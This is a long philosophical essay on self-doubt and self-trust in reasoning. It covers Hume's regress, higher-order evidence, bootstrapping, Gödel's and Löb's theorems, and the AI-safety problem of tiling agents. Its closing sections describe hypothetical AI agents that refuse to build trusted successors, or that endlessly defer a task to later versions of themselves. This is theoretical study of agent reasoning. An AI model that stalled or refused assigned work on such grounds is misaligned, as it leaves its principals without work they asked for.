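Hume then extends the point to the simplest sums. A long addition consists of many small ones, and if each small one were certain, the total would be too. Since nobody claims certainty for the total, the small sums are not certain either. Hume therefore casts doubt on Descartes' example of two and three making five without mentioning a deceiving God. But his argument gives only a very slight reason to doubt the small sum. Someone who gets one small addition in a million wrong still has a 0.999 probability of getting a thousand right.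 She may also be more reliable when adding two and three on their own than when adding them halfway down a long column.

Hume adds that the mathematician's estimate of her own reliability is also a judgement that may be wrong, so she has to allow for that too. She may then misjudge this second allowance, and so on for ever. Hume claims that each new doubt removes some of the remaining confidence, and that no finite quantity can survive endless reductions. If people followed their reason strictly, the result would be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

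Hume did not think anyone could end up in this state. He writes that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe and feel. After one or two corrections, the reasoning becomes strained, the ideas grow faint, and further doubts stop having any effect. He concludes that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought, because repeated doubts would have destroyed a belief that rested on thought alone.

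Hume rejects a quick way of dismissing the sceptic, which is to say that strong sceptical arguments show that reason has some force, while weak ones cannot overthrow it. The sceptic's argument gets its authority from reason, so as it weakens reason, it also weakens itself. Plantinga could give the same answer to a naturalist who says that Plantinga's argument undermines itself.

Critics have mostly been harsh about the regress. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the Australian philosopher David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

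### Why endless doubts can leave confidence standing

Hume is wrong that an endless series of reductions must end in nothing. If every doubt removes a tenth of the remaining confidence, then confidence does tend to zero, with about 0.35 left after ten doubts and 0.12 after twenty. But suppose the doubts remove 10 per cent, then 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, and so on. Starting from full confidence, what remains is

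0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … ≈ 0.89

however long the series goes on. In general, if each doubt removes a fraction d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, all smaller than one, some confidence survives exactly when the sum d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + … is finite. Here the sum is 0.111….

The later reductions will probably be small. Suppose the mathematician believes she gets one answer in ten wrong. If she has misjudged that rate by two percentage points, her confidence in the answer should change by only two points. A mistake about how well she estimates such rates would matter even less.

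A further doubt may not reduce her confidence. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, points out that we need not think we are more likely to be overconfident than underconfident. If the mathematician comes to suspect that her error rate is either 5 or 15 per cent, and thinks these equally likely, her average chance of being right is still 0.90. If she tends to underrate her own accuracy and thinks 5 per cent three times as likely as 15, it rises to 0.925.

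It is also unclear what Hume's reductions are supposed to reduce. If they reduced a mathematician's probability for a theorem to zero, she would be certain that the theorem was *false*, which is not what the sceptic wants. A person who learns that her reasoning on a yes/no question is worthless should return to whatever she would have thought without it, perhaps fifty-fifty. Hume's argument makes more sense if the reductions apply to the support that her reasoning provides, but that support need not shrink to nothing either.

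Hume's demand for the first correction still stands. A mathematician who knows that one in ten of her new proofs has been wrong should not be certain of the one she has just finished, however clear it looks. If she also misremembers one result in fifty, her confidence when she later recalls this one should be about 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.88. Burge and Wright would let her rely on her faculties until she has a specific reason not to. But everyone who has done much mathematics has made mistakes, and Hume can say that this history is such a reason.

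### A long chain of good steps

Schechter uses self-doubt to argue against *closure*, the principle that a person is justified in believing whatever she competently deduces from beliefs she is justified in holding. Many philosophers find this principle obvious.

Closure already faces a problem when there are many premises. Suppose someone lists thousands of things she justifiably believes and deduces that they are all true. Since she knows that some of her beliefs are wrong, she should think this conclusion false. The usual explanation is that each premise has a small risk of being false, and the risks add up when she combines them. A deduction from a *single* premise seems to avoid this problem, because if one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first.

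In Schechter's counterexample, a person starts from one justified premise and correctly makes a very long series of simple deductions, each from the result of the last. By the end she should think it likely that she has gone wrong somewhere, so it would be irresponsible of her to believe the conclusion with much confidence. Yet no particular step gives her a special reason for suspicion. Schechter concludes that her justified confidence falls very slightly with each inference, even a perfect one. He finds the same worry in John Locke, who compared a truth reached by a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing dimmer each time.

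If Schechter is right, the view that memory preserves a proof's support for its conclusion needs amending, because even a flawless long proof gives its author less than full support.

One might reply that the reasoner with the long proof is justified in believing the theorem and merely unsure that she is justified. This reply extends the British philosopher Timothy Williamson's claim, about cases with many premises, that a person can know a conclusion without knowing that she knows it. Schechter answers with an example from Elga. A pilot works out which way to turn, then learns that she is flying high enough that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. In fact she is unaffected, and her calculation is correct. Schechter thinks it would still be irresponsible to turn without checking, which suggests that she is no longer justified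 in full confidence about the direction, and not just about her own state of mind.

His view also faces a regress. If the mathematician should check every rule she reasons by, she should also check the rules she uses for checking, which leaves no rule she may simply follow. Schechter answers that people should police their reasoning as much as is reasonable given their limited time and ability. A more capable reasoner therefore has more checking to do. This standard doesn't fix an exact stopping point, but it gives Hume's regress a sensible end, because at some point further checking isn't worth the time and effort. Schechter notes that too much checking may even introduce more errors than it removes.

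### Evidence that one's judgement is impaired

A general history of mistakes usually justifies only a small discount. Philosophers have learned more from cases in which a person receives striking news about her own judgement. They call such news *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well she has reasoned, as opposed to first-order evidence about the question itself. In an example from De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), someone who expects a sunny day sees black clouds, which are first-order evidence that he is wrong. If he learned instead that his forecasts are usually too optimistic, he would have higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who is sure she has identified the right person, and then reads that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress.

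The name is recent, but *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces the idea back to ancient and modern scepticism, including Descartes'.

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives several cases that others have since debated. In one, a doctor has diagnosed a patient when a nurse reminds the doctor that he has been awake for 36 hours. In another, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks that the doctor should be less confident until he has rechecked his reasoning, and that each friend should become about equally confident in the two figures.

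In his most useful case for Descartes' doubt, a drug leaves people feeling normal, but 80 per cent of those who take it almost always get simple logic puzzles wrong while remaining extremely confident. The other 20 per cent are immune. A volunteer drinks a coffee and then answers a practice question, which asks what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, since if he were a bull he would be a fierce one. The experimenters then tell her that the coffee contained the drug.

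Christensen thinks her confidence should drop sharply, even if she is one of the lucky 20 per cent. The premises still guarantee the answer, but she cannot trust her own impression that they do. She therefore has to set her reasons aside to some extent, which Christensen calls *bracketing* them. A friend who knows all the same facts but drank ordinary coffee does not have to bracket anything.

If the volunteer refused to set aside her reasons, she could argue that Ferdinand is clearly not a bull, that she therefore got the answer right, and that she must be immune to the drug. Christensen finds this absurd, because people affected by the drug could argue the same way from their wrong answers. Her mistake is to rely on the reasoning in doubt to show that it is reliable, although her argument does not assume its conclusion in any ordinary way.

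The timing of the impairment also matters. If the volunteer had solved the puzzle the day before taking the drug and remembered her answer perfectly, she could use it to check today's, and the remembered conclusion would be more trustworthy than the fresh one. Christensen rules this out by supposing that the drug may also distort memories of earlier opinions. Descartes' student has no such safe period, because whatever made her mind did so before she proved anything.

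Christensen argues that even a perfect logician has to take such evidence seriously. She could receive strong but misleading evidence that someone had given her a drug that creates the illusion of "seeing clearly and distinctly" what is not so, and it would be irrational for her to ignore it just because she is in fact perfect. She would then understand a proof completely but could not rationally fully believe its conclusion. Christensen concludes that responding reasonably to higher-order evidence can require a person to fall short of another ideal of rationality, such as believing what logic supports. Knoks, in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, develops this idea by giving up the usual assumption that the requirements of rationality are strict.

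### Does correct reasoning keep its force?

Philosophers who think the two friends should move towards each other's answers hold a *conciliatory* view of disagreement. Their opponents think that a person who has reasoned correctly may keep her conclusion, because her reasons are still just as good.

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, the American philosopher Michael Titelbaum defends the opposing view. His Fixed Point Thesis holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. He starts from the widely accepted principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose the mathematician's evidence requires her to believe a lemma, but misleading testimony makes it rational for her to believe that rationality forbids this. She could then rationally believe the lemma while also believing it irrational to do so, which the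 principle rules out. Misleading evidence therefore cannot make it rational for her to be wrong about what her evidence requires.

Titelbaum infers that when two people disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should stick to her answer. *Rationality's Fixed Point* also concludes that some a priori justification is indefeasible, so no later evidence can take it away. Descartes wanted knowledge that was secure in this way, and on Titelbaum's view the atheist geometer might have some. But no one, including the geometer, can tell from the inside whether they have such knowledge or have made a mistake.

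As Titelbaum states it, the thesis forbids only false beliefs about what rationality requires, so a volunteer who has taken the drug could suspend judgement about whether her premises support her answer without violating it. He also evaluates whole states of mind, and doesn't claim that people ought to adopt only flawless ones. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against the thesis, starting from the ordinary thought that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

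Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, attacks the conciliatory side more directly. She imagines a mountaineer who has correctly checked his rope and anchor several times, and then learns that he may have mild hypoxia. A correct rule of reasoning tells him to believe that the anchor is safe. Another apparently correct rule tells him to give up any belief if he has strong evidence that it came from a faulty process. He cannot follow both, and Lasonen-Aarnio argues that nobody has explained satisfactorily which rule should win:

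- There might be just one complicated rule that covers every possible situation. She doubts that anyone could state such a rule or use it as a guide.
- The mountaineer might face a genuine dilemma in which he is bound to do something irrational. But most people who believe in higher-order evidence think he clearly ought to check the anchor, and the two rules alone do not explain why that would be the lesser failure.
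- A further rule might rank the others. But he could also get evidence that he is applying that further rule badly, so he would need another rule above it, and so on without end, unless one rule were immune to doubt.

The last option resembles Hume's regress, except that each step adds a rule instead of reducing confidence. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even if the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is irrational. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that one of her main arguments depends on an unjustified assumption, and that an account of what justifies withholding judgement would remove the remaining conflict.

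Her challenge is serious if the aim is a complete theory of rational belief. It helps much less in deciding what the mountaineer or the volunteer should do. Suppose a hundred people take Christensen's drug and answer the question about Ferdinand. All of them feel sure of their answers, but only about twenty are right. If they all keep their confidence, about eighty will be confidently wrong. They cannot follow the advice to stay confident only if they reasoned correctly, because each thinks she did. Titelbaum and Lasonen-Aarnio can reply that a good policy for a group does not settle whether one member's belief is rational, and this seems fair. But a reasoner who wonders how far to trust herself is asking for a policy, so the conciliatory view is the better guide for her purpose.

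Conciliatory philosophers disagree about how large the discount should be. Christensen reports that some people would put the volunteer's confidence at no more than 20 per cent, some would leave it untouched, and others would choose something in between. *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016) compares two general ways of taking evidence of one's own possible error into account. Christensen finds that under the more promising one, people would fairly often hold beliefs they think they ought not to hold, and he suggests that this may not be so bad. The conciliatory view also applies to itself. Christensen told the online magazine 3:16 AM that he is less confident in it than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed with him, though probably more confident than he should be by its standard.

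In all these cases, the person has some judgement left that the news does not affect. The volunteer can still understand the experimenters and do simple arithmetic with their percentages. Christensen answered "It beats me" when asked what someone should believe after taking a drug that distorts beliefs about everything, including how to cope with the drug. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, doubts that anyone can justify a principle that tells people to give up their beliefs in cases like the drug without also telling them to give up everything. If she is right, the discounting view has no principled way to stop short of Descartes' doubt. In practice, people can discount for impairments they have evidence about, but only by trusting the rest of their minds.

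### When rechecking stops helping

The tired doctor and the merchant with a long column of figures can both catch mistakes by doing the work again. They are unlikely to make the same slip twice, so getting the same answer again is good evidence that it is right. But a fault built in by the reasoner's maker would produce the same wrong answer every time, so the reasoner should expect the answers to agree whether or not they are right.

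Suppose the mathematician is trying to answer a yes/no question. To begin with, she thinks the two answers equally likely. She knows that on questions like this she slips one time in ten, independently on each run. She also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her maker gave her a fault that produces the same wrong answer to this question on every run. She works through the question n times and gets the same answer each time. This could have happened in three ways:

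- She has no fault and never slipped, which has probability 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ.
- She has no fault but slipped every time, which has probability 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.
- She has the fault, which has probability 0.01 however many runs she does.

Her answer is right only if she has no fault and never slipped. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, her confidence should therefore be that case's share of the total:

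confidence = (0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01)

| Runs, all agreeing | Confidence that the answer is right | Chance that she has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 0.338 | 0.662 |

The first few runs raise her confidence a great deal, because she is very unlikely to have slipped every time. After the third, each further agreement *lowers* it. A merely fallible mathematician would disagree with herself about twice in twenty runs, and would get through all twenty without a slip only about 12 per cent of the time, while a mathematician with the fault would always get the same answer. By fifty runs, a fault that started with a 1 per cent chance has become the more likely explanation of the agreement.

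A driver can make the same inference from a fuel gauge. If the needle normally trembles on rough roads but has not moved for an hour today, he should suspect it is stuck.

A single disagreement would therefore make the mathematician more confident in the majority answer than unanimity would. If nineteen runs gave one answer and one gave the other, she could rule out the fault, because it never varies, and be almost certain of the majority answer. If the fault were impossible, twenty unanimous runs would be slightly better evidence than nineteen out of twenty.

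These figures depend on her knowing that she slips one time in ten. If she slips only once in a thousand runs, as she might with two plus three, she would expect a healthy mind to give twenty agreeing answers, and her confidence is about 0.99. Getting the same answer each time she rechecks an easy sum is therefore no reason to suspect a planted fault, but it also doesn't reduce the 1 per cent chance that she has one.

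The runs also have to be independent. Someone who goes over the same proof five times in an afternoon remembers what she thought an hour ago, so she will tend to repeat her mistakes. Descartes' advice to rehearse a chain of reasoning until she can go through it almost without a pause makes the runs even less independent. Their agreement is then weaker evidence about whether the answer is right and whether she has a fault.

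A clever maker could hide the fault from this test. Suppose he gives her a mind that produces the wrong answer nine times in ten and the right one otherwise. Her answers will then vary just as often as those of a healthy but fallible mathematician. However many times she repeats the question, she cannot tell from the pattern of answers whether she has the fault. If nearly all her answers agree, her confidence should be 0.99 and can go no higher, because the original 1 per cent doubt remains. She can reduce that doubt only with a check that does not share the fault.

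The 1 per cent chance of a fault is an assumption, and Cass's answer depends heavily on it. After three agreeing runs, her confidence would be 0.997 if the chance were 0.1 per cent, and 0.867 if it were 10 per cent. Cass cannot defend any of these figures, though a reasoner with records of similar minds might be able to defend one, and researchers can measure some error rates in language models directly.

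Schechter discusses an argument that a reasoner cannot rationally suspect her most basic rules. He adapts it from the American philosopher David Lewis, who imagined *Consumer Reports* rating consumer magazines and giving a rival a better rating than itself. Readers would not know what to do, because the rating would require them both to follow the magazine's advice and not to follow it. Similarly, if a reasoner's basic rules led her to believe that one of them was faulty, they would require her both to use that rule and not to use it. According to the argument, she can therefore never be justified in this belief.

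Schechter doubts this conclusion. He imagines someone watching a video of a person who repeatedly blunders by using a certain rule. The viewer can reasonably decide that the rule is unreliable, and it would be very strange if he had to take that judgement back after recognising himself in the video. Schechter suspects that rationality sometimes requires people to accept this kind of incoherence, although he is not fully confident.

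Even after accepting what the video shows, the viewer may be unable to stop using the rule. Egan and Elga advised people with an unreliable faculty to suspend judgement, but Christensen describes someone who cannot. A psychologist tells a man that he underestimates people with certain accents, that his attempts to compensate will fail, and that he will keep forming these opinions involuntarily. Christensen thinks the only rational attitude the man can take may be to believe that he is unreliable. Descartes' student would be in the same position if she learned of a planted fault in her geometry, because she cannot help assenting to a proof while she follows it. But she could refuse to rely on the theorem once she stopped looking at the proof.

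## Can a reasoner prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Rechecking an answer could not remove the mathematician's 1 per cent suspicion that her maker had planted a fault in her. She might hope to remove it by arguing that she reasons well in general. The obvious way is to list a thousand conclusions she has reached, note that every one is true, and infer that her reasoning is reliable.

A reasoner might try to show that she reasons well by listing her past conclusions and marking which were true, but she can mark them only by reasoning. The American philosopher William Alston called this *epistemic circularity*, because she supports the reliability of a faculty with beliefs that come from that faculty. He pointed out in 1986 that such a track-record argument does not assume its conclusion, since no entry on the list mentions her reliability. If she does reason well, and can know things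 without first showing that she does, she may know every entry and the conclusion too. Alston objected that an unreliable faculty would pass the same test. A fortune-teller could use her crystal ball to check a thousand of its own answers and find no errors.

### Support that comes too cheaply

Jonathan Vogel, another American epistemologist, showed in 2000 how easy such support can be to get. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, although she has no idea how reliable it is. When the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads full, so she concludes that it was right this time. After a few weeks of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge does work, reliabilists seem committed to saying that she knew each time how much fuel she had, so they can hardly deny that she now knows the gauge is accurate, even though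 she has never checked it against anything else.

Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Vogel was attacking reliabilism, but Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any view that lets a person learn from a faculty before she knows it is reliable. In one of his examples, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white.

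The best explanation of why Roxanne's procedure is worthless is probably that she would have reached the same verdict about a broken gauge. The mathematician's list has the same defect when the fault is planted. If the fault makes it seem obvious to her that every statement implies its converse, she will mark the conclusions it produced as true. The list can still expose random slips, since she may notice today what she missed last year.

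### Circles that start in doubt

Ernest Sosa defends some circular support. He distinguishes *animal knowledge*, a true belief that comes from a reliable faculty, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires understanding why that faculty is a good source of beliefs. He reads Descartes as moving from the first to the second. On this reading, the atheist geometer's cognitio is animal knowledge, and Descartes reaches scientia by using clear perceptions to prove that a God exists whose truthfulness explains why those perceptions are true. Sosa thinks this is no worse than using our eyes to study how eyes work, since any account of all our faculties has to come from those faculties.

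The fortune-teller could also tell a coherent story, in which a kindly spirit guides her crystal ball. Sosa answers that coherence is not enough, because the fortune-teller's beliefs did not come from a reliable source. Other people therefore have a good reason to ignore her, but she could give the same reason for ignoring them.

Michael Bergmann, one of Plantinga's critics, sees no harm in a person using a faculty to learn that it is reliable if she has never seriously questioned it. But if she begins by doubting the faculty, or by being seriously unsure of it, he thinks she needs support from another source. Reid had similarly argued that when someone's honesty is in question, it is ridiculous to take his own word for it.

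Descartes' student is hard to classify because she isn't questioning her reasoning while she follows the proof of God. But she took up the proof because she was questioning it, and she has stopped thinking about the question without answering it, so the circularity of her argument seems to be the harmful kind. Peirce was right that few people seriously doubt their own reasoning. On Bergmann's view, those who don't may use their reasoning to discover its strengths and weaknesses, even though this is circular.

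### Turning proofs into numbers

Logicians have an exact result about a narrower question, which is whether a system for proving theorems can prove that it proves only truths.

A *proof system* consists of axioms and of rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check it line by line. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction. The lemma about even squares is easy to prove in PA.

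A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound, because it can prove a false sentence without also proving its negation.

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel found a way to express facts about a system's proofs as facts about numbers. He gave every sentence and every list of sentences a code number, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. "PA proves P" then becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. Logicians write this claim as □P, and one can ask whether PA proves it.

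Trusting PA about a sentence P means accepting that if PA proves P, then P is true, written □P → P. Full self-trust would mean proving □P → P in PA for every sentence P. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetic sentences, so PA cannot express its own soundness in one sentence.

According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result, now called *Löb's theorem*. If PA proves □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true"), then PA proves P. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

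### Löb's theorem in steps

The derivation uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- *Checking*: if PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, because confirming that a list of sentences is a proof is only a calculation.
- *Combining*: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If an implication and its first part are both provable, so is its second part.
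- *Checking from inside*: PA proves □P → □□P. This is the checking property, stated and proved within PA.

Gödel's coding also allows sentences that refer to themselves. For any sentence P, there is a sentence L such that PA proves that L is equivalent to (□L → P). L amounts to "If PA proves this sentence, then P."

Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → P), from the way L is built.
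2. □L → □(□L → P), by checking line 1 and then combining.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), by combining again.
4. □L → □□L, by checking from inside.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the supposition that PA proves □P → P.
7. L, because line 6 is just what L amounts to.
8. □L, by checking line 7.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses self-trust, the assumption that P is true if PA proves it, only at line 6, but this is enough to yield a proof of P. For example, let P be "91 is prime". PA proves that 91 is not prime, since it is 7 times 13. If PA also proved "If PA proves that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime", the nine lines would yield a proof that 91 is prime, and PA would be inconsistent. PA can prove the corresponding statement for 7 without this problem because it already proves that 7 is prime, so the statement adds nothing.

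*Math for AI safety* (2026) and nLab's *Löb's theorem* both explain that Gödel's theorem follows by letting P be a contradiction. □P → P is then equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so by Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

The derivation works for any system with the three properties and enough arithmetic to build L. If such a system is consistent, there are sentences it does not prove, and for each such sentence P, it also fails to prove □P → P. *Löb-Safe Logics* finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also run into trouble, becoming inconsistent once they contain sentences like L. It offers two replacements that avoid the result.

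### What a self-proof would be worth

These theorems give no reason to think that PA, or anyone's reasoning, is unsound. Every sound system of this kind has this limit, so a reasoner who finds it in her own reasoning has not found evidence of a flaw.

A reasoner would not gain much from a proof of her own soundness, even if she had one. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent and □P → P (if P is provable, then P) for every P. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so a mathematician whose formal system did so, in Gödel's sense, should be alarmed.

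Even if a reasoner were certain that its system was consistent, the system could still contain a planted fault. Suppose someone adds to PA the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, yet the new system is consistent too, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. Looking for a contradiction among the new system's theorems would therefore never expose the fault, and a reasoner who checked its proofs would find them all valid.

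### One derivation at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks people have concluded too much from Gödel's theorem. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he accepts the theorem but denies that the sentence it concerns faithfully expresses consistency. That sentence covers all numbers at once, and PA's axioms do not rule out *non-standard* numbers, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on and are not codes of any real proof. He prefers to express consistency as an endless series of claims: 0 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on. Logicians already knew that PA proves each of these. Artemov adds a *selector*, a mechanical recipe that takes any derivation and produces a proof in PA that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, and he shows that PA can prove the recipe always works.

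The selector first finds how complex the formulas in the derivation are. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity. The selector uses the definition that covers the formulas in the derivation to show that the axioms used are true and that each step preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line.

Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends the method to standard set theory, where the single consistency sentence is still unprovable. However, Artemov reports that PA cannot give a selector proof of consistency for any system that includes both PA and Gödel's consistency sentence for PA. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) describes this kind of result as a firm upper limit on his programme, but selectors as a useful technical tool.

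This can reassure a doubter about a particular derivation, because PA can prove that it does not end in a contradiction. But PA's general theorem is only that every derivation has a PA proof that it does not end in a contradiction. To conclude that no derivation does, she has to assume that what PA proves is true, and Löb's theorem implies that she cannot justify that assumption within PA.

Artemov describes a trick selector that PA also proves to be successful. It checks whether the derivation ends in 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this, and if it does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive whatever it needs. Because PA's proof of success doesn't rule out such tricks, Artemov also asks for an ordinary mathematical argument that people can follow and assess. He uses the formal version only to certify that the argument needs no assumptions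 beyond PA's. The ordinary argument is also his answer to the objection that an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. This is a fair answer for mathematicians who trust their ability to follow the argument, but Descartes' student began by asking whether she could trust that ability.

### Vouching for a weaker system

Adding to PA, for every sentence P, the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" gives a larger system, PA₁, that proves PA is consistent. If PA is sound, the new axioms are all true, so PA₁ is sound too. But PA₁ cannot prove all the corresponding statements about itself, or its own consistency, because Löb's theorem also applies to provability in PA₁. Adding those statements as axioms gives PA₂, which has the same limitation, and so on without end.

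Someone who doubts PA gains nothing by moving to these stronger systems, since PA₁ proves everything that PA proves and more. The regress resembles the one Lasonen-Aarnio found in rules for handling higher-order evidence. Moving to a stronger system does help someone who already trusts it and wants to know whether a weaker one is safe to use.

### Trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) used Löb's theorem to pose a problem about agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

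Suppose a robot runs a factory and acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, using PA together with a description of the factory. It considers building a faster robot that follows the same rule. To approve the plan it needs to prove something like this:

1. The new robot will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If the new robot has proved that an action is safe, it is safe.
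3. So whatever the new robot does will be safe.

The old robot can verify line 1 from the new robot's design. Line 2 is □P → P for every sentence P of the form "this action is safe". Since both robots reason in the same system, the old one can prove line 2 only for actions it can already prove safe. It also can't prove that their shared system is consistent, and if the system is inconsistent, the new robot might find a proof that burning down the factory is safe. The old robot therefore refuses to build a machine that follows the same rule it does. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

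The new robot might be the old one a day later. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that cannot trust its own reasoning should even think its continued existence is valuable.

The old robot could avoid line 2 by checking each of the new robot's proofs in advance, but then it would have no use for a faster robot. *Vingean reflection* gives an example of the trust the old robot needs. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves. They ran it because they understood how it searched for moves, which gave them good abstract grounds to believe it would try to win and be good at it.

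The Löbian obstacle does not affect ordinary memory. A program that proves a theorem, stores it and deletes the proof can go on using the theorem as a premise. Burge thinks the mathematician uses her lemma this way on Friday. She would need line 2 only if she had stored "I once proved the lemma" and had to infer the lemma from that, which is closer to Chisholm's account. The obstacle concerns conclusions that nobody has reached yet. It would affect the mathematician if she had to decide on Monday whether to accept whatever she would prove on Friday.

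A robot that reasons in PA₁ can approve a successor that reasons in PA, but that successor cannot approve another robot that reasons in PA. Starting from PA₁₀₀ would allow a hundred generations of approved successors, each reasoning in a weaker system than the last. A system can thus certify a weaker system, but not itself or a stronger one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far when it infers from this obstacle that no system can fully certify its successor.

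### Weaker kinds of trust

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's study of how an agent can reason reliably about later, much more intelligent versions of itself. They warn that an agent can also trust too easily. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed, today or later, and can prove that its successors will make sure this happens. It leaves the job to tomorrow's agent, which reasons in the same way and leaves it to the next. No agent ever presses the button, although each has a proof that it will be pressed.

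The mathematician Nik Weaver tried changing the logic. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), all agents reason in the same system, but each acts on its own standard for when a claim is assertible. The standards appear to get stricter from one agent to the next, so each agent can accept what its successor does. But the numbers marking the standards have no definite values, and the standards are in effect all equivalent. Weaver admits the system is nonstandard and thinks the problem is unlikely to have a standard solution.

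Self-trust sometimes succeeds because it is self-fulfilling. FairBot is a program for a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. It reads the other player's source code and cooperates if it can prove in PA that the other player will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate, although it might seem that each would have to wait for the other. Let P be "both cooperate". If PA proves P, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. *Math for AI safety* calls the result deeply surprising. It gives a mathematician little reason for self-trust, because proving a theorem about even numbers is not what makes it true.

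Real programs cannot search forever. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k steps or symbols. Roughly, if a system can prove, for every large enough k, that a claim is true if it has a proof within the limit, then the claim has such a proof. Two copies of FairBot will therefore still cooperate if their limit is large enough, and limiting the length of proofs is not a general way around the obstacle. Critch assumed that a system can verify a proof of a given length with a proof that is only proportionally longer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the theorem still holds if the length of the verifying proof grows as some fixed power of the original proof's length.

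The most developed alternative replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities day by day. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market. The procedure is a *logical inductor*, meaning that it sets the prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

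Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Write P_now for its present probabilities and P_later for those it will have on some later day. Then, roughly, for any sentence φ and any threshold p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the reasoner learned that it would later be more than 90 per cent confident of a theorem, it would be at least about 90 per cent confident now, without seeing the reasons. The factory robot needed this attitude but could not have it. This attitude does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never claims that its later confidence guarantees the truth.

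The guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also doesn't protect against a planted fault, because it applies to logical inductors built on any consistent system with enough arithmetic, including PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Such an inductor would trust its later selves just as much, even as they became more certain of a falsehood.

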